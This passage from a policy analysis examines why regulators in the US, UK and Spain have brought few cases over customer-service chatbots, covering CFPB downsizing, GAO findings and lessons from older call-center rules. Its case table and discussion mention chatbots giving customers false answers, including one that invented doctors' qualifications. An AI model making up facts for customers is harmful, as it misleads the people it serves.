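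Under the opinion, the customer with the $35 late fee could ask when the bank had credited her payment, without mentioning the statute, and the bank would have to answer correctly. It wouldn't have to refund the fee. It also wouldn't have to let her speak to a person, since a bank may answer through any channel it likes. The CFPB noted that it had never brought an enforcement action under the section, which had been in force since 2011, and said it wouldn't seek money for violations that occurred before February 2024.

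The bureau planned the single-button rule in August 2024 and also expected to identify when using a chatbot was unlawful, as Venable's *CFPB to Tackle Customer Service, Chatbots* (2024) noted. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider similar requirements for phone, broadband and cable companies, according to TCPAWorld's *Time Is Money Initiative* (2024).

Under the new administration, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents on May 12, 2025, including the 2023 opinion (Federal Register, 2025). The bureau cited that opinion as an example of guidance that went beyond the statute, but it objected to what the opinion said about charging customers for information, not to what it said about chatbots. It also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, to avoid duplicating the work of other regulators. Section 1034(c) itself is still in force.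 NCLC (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, but a judge may give them less weight.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported twice on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). For its first report, published in January 2026, the GAO couldn't get a meeting with CFPB officials, who cited ongoing litigation. The bureau had dropped 17 of the 34 enforcement actions under way at the end of January 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). Congress had lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, according to Orrick's *GAO issues report on status of CFPB’s reorganization efforts*.

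GAO published the second report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, on December 1, 2026. The table combines its figures with others from the full text, as reported in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026).

| | Earlier | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,748 (January 2025) | 1,069 (July 2026) |
| Staff under the proposed cuts | | 556 |
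| New enforcement cases | 8 to 56 a year | 1 between April 2025 and October 2026 |
| Examinations under way | | 83% closed |
| Enforcement cases under way | | 57% dismissed or withdrawn |

The bureau started one case in a period when, at its earlier average of about 29 a year, it would have started more than 40. That case didn't involve chatbots. It was against Synapse, a financial technology company that couldn't account for $60 million to $90 million of customers' deposits, and it ended in a $1 fine. Synapse was bankrupt, and even a token penalty can make its customers eligible for money from the bureau's fund for victims.

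Examinations probably matter more than lawsuits for automated service, because an examiner can demand transcripts and escalation records that no customer could get. The CFPB said in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) that it had closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, 76% of the total. It said it aimed to fix tangible harms that are clearly within its authority.

The proposed 67% cut is measured against the bureau's staff before people began to leave. Going from 1,069 employees to 556 would be a further cut of 48%. Courts have delayed the cuts so far. An appeals court blocked immediate cuts in June 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement that freezes mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The Senate Banking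 Committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote in September (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026). Later that month a third judge ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully when it tried to stop the bureau's funding (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

Complaints keep growing. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. The extra steps the bureau added to its complaint form in February haven't brought the total down, and in the summer it stopped publishing customers' own accounts of what happened, arguing that they were often misleading and of little benefit (Bracken, 2026). That makes it much harder for outsiders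 to count complaints about chatbots, which the bureau never did itself. Its general counsel, Victoria Dorfman, told the GAO that its handling of complaints "is functioning well" and becoming more efficient. That may be true of forwarding complaints to companies, but forwarding them doesn't replace examining the companies.

### Who else could act

In its May 2025 notice, the CFPB named the FTC and the states among the authorities that could do the work instead. The FTC can sue over deceptive practices, whether the deception comes from a person or a machine, but its powers don't extend to banks, which other federal agencies supervise.

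State attorneys general can enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act, but they can't sue a national bank under the act itself, only under the CFPB's regulations. This is a large gap because many of the largest banks are national, though attorneys general can still use their own states' laws. After the CFPB dropped its cases against Capital One and the operator of the payment service Zelle, New York's attorney general filed similar ones, as Legum and colleagues describe. States also have less help with this added work because the CFPB, according to the GAO, has stopped taking part in joint examinations with them.

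New York City's consumer department looks more willing than most to enforce the rules. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes its first months under Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The department sued the delivery company Motoclick and its chief executive over couriers' pay, took part in a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms, and won a judgment of over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. None of these cases concerned a customer service bot, but the settlement includes monthly reports from the companies, which would suit a rule against doom loops because the evidence is in company logs.

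In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies directly since April 2025. Before that, it had to take them to court. That November, it opened its first investigations under the new powers, into eight businesses' online prices and sales pressure. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, oversees banks, and its Consumer Duty has required them since 2023 to support customers without unreasonable barriers. A chatbot that gives customers no way to reach a person could break that duty, even though the UK has no general right to a human.

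Spain's three-minute rule isn't binding yet, so no company has broken it. Regional authorities handle most consumer cases in Spain, and some may be stricter than others. The general maximum fine for very serious breaches is €1 million or a multiple of the illegal profit. The national ministry has shown that it will use such powers. In 2024 it fined five budget airlines a total of €179 million, mostly for charging extra for things like hand luggage. The airlines challenged the fines in court.

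### Counting the cases

No public register marks cases that involve a customer service bot, so any count may miss some. The table lists the most relevant of the better-known customer service cases.

| Case | Who brought it | What went wrong | Did it rest on automated replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Germany, 2017) | Consumer federation | An email address answered everyone with the same automatic message | Yes |
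| Vonage (US, 2022) | FTC | Customers could cancel only through staff who were hard to reach | No |
| Toyota Motor Credit (US, 2023) | CFPB | Hotline staff stalled customers who wanted to cancel extras | No |
| Apple and Goldman Sachs (US, 2024) | CFPB | Apple didn't pass on tens of thousands of card disputes | No, but a change in an online process caused many of the failures |
| SiriusXM (US, 2024) | New York's attorney general | Customers had to sit through long calls or chats with staff to cancel | No |
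| Air AI (US, 2025) | FTC | The company allegedly misled businesses that bought its conversational AI | No, on its own sales claims |
| Aesthetify (Germany, 2026) | Consumer association | A chatbot invented the doctors' qualifications | Yes |

Of the seven cases, only the two brought by consumer associations rest on what an automated system told people. Among the five from public authorities, the Apple case comes closest. In 2020 Apple added a second form to the process for disputing a charge, and when customers didn't fill it out, their disputes never reached the bank, Goldman Sachs. The CFPB had warned that chatbots could fail to recognize disputes, and here a form caused the same problem. Apple paid a $25 million fine, and Goldman Sachs paid a $45 million fine plus at least $19.8 million to customers.

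Cases over doom loops are missing partly because companies haven't broken the law. Until recently, few laws required a company to offer a way out. This is a poor explanation for the missing cases over false answers, since bans on deception are decades old and the Hamm court readily applied one to a chatbot.

Another explanation is that the laws are too new. California's AB 1609 and Spain's law aren't enforceable yet, New York City hasn't adopted its rule, and the EU's duty to disclose AI has applied only since August. This is probably the main reason there are no cases about reaching a person. It is also the easiest explanation to test, because it will no longer be convincing if there are still no cases by the end of 2028.

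The CFPB's staff shortage clearly matters now, but the bureau also brought no well-known chatbot case in the about 19 months after its warning when it was fully staffed. Investigations can take longer than that, so the bureau may have closed some before they finished. Examiners may also have told banks to fix their chatbots during confidential examinations, but outsiders can't check either possibility.

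Lack of evidence seems the best explanation for why false answers go unchecked. Each one may cost a customer $35, few customers keep the transcript, and complaint records don't show which complaints involve automated service. Both German cases avoided this problem because anyone could write to the address or question the chatbot. A public authority could do the same with an afternoon of one employee's time.

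### What older service rules suggest

Lawmakers have regulated phone lines and refunds for decades, and that record gives some idea of which enforcement methods work. The evidence is indirect, since few of those rules had a comparison group.

Fines tend to be small next to what a company gains by delay. In November 2022 the US Department of Transportation announced that six airlines had paid more than $600 million in overdue refunds, most of it for flights canceled during the pandemic. The fines came to $7.25 million, or about 1.2% of the refunds. Frontier refunded $222 million and paid a $2.2 million fine. If an airline would otherwise have to borrow that $222 million at 3% a year, it saves about $6.7 million in interest for each year it delays. The refunds helped customers far more than the fines did, but a company that only has to repay what it owes late has little reason to pay on time.

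Refund orders also depend on whether the regulator keeps enforcing them. In 2024 the CFPB ordered Navy Federal Credit Union to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees and pay a $15 million fine. The bureau canceled the refund order in July 2025. According to Legum and colleagues, the credit union had paid the fine by then but has not issued any of the refunds. The bureau also released Toyota Motor Credit, which is in the table, from paying refunds.

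Private suits don't depend on who runs the regulator, but for small losses they work only if the law sets a fixed sum. The US law on unwanted robocalls gives people $500 per illegal call, and the EU's rules on flight delays give passengers €250 to €600. The customer who needed a 78% chance of winning to risk $125 in tribunal fees over $35 would need only 20% if the law gave her $500. However, fixed sums also attract people who look for technical violations. The robocall law has led to a large number of class actions, and businesses have long complained that many of them concern harmless mistakes. AB 1609 avoids that problem by leaving suits to prosecutors, but it also gives up the advantage of private suits.

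A time limit is weak if nobody measures the waits. Under US federal standards dating from the early 1990s, cable companies must answer the phone within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time under normal conditions, but they don't have to buy equipment or run surveys to measure this unless a history of complaints shows a clear failure. Cable companies spent much of the following decades near the bottom of customer satisfaction rankings. Local monopolies were surely part of the reason, but the rule was also flawed, because customers had to complain in large numbers before companies had to measure their waits. AB 1609 has a similar weakness, because it doesn't require companies to record waiting times.

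Private insurers in Medicare, the US health program for older people, must answer 80% of calls within 30 seconds and keep the average hold to two minutes. The agency that runs Medicare has testers call the insurers. The results on help for callers who are deaf or don't speak English count toward published ratings, which affect how much the insurers are paid. In 2024 UnitedHealthcare sued over a single disputed test call that had lowered some of its ratings, and a federal court in Texas ordered the agency to recalculate them. The case shows that companies pay attention to published results when money depends on them, and that a rating shouldn't depend on one call.

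Spain's outside audits may produce better waiting-time data than either American system, provided the auditors are strict with the companies that choose and pay them. But waiting times don't show whether the answers are right. In 2004, GAO staff made 420 calls to Medicare's public helpline and asked questions with known answers. The human representatives answered accurately 61% of the time. At 10 minutes a call, the test would take 70 hours, and a regulator could run the same one on a bank's chatbot without asking for the bank's records.
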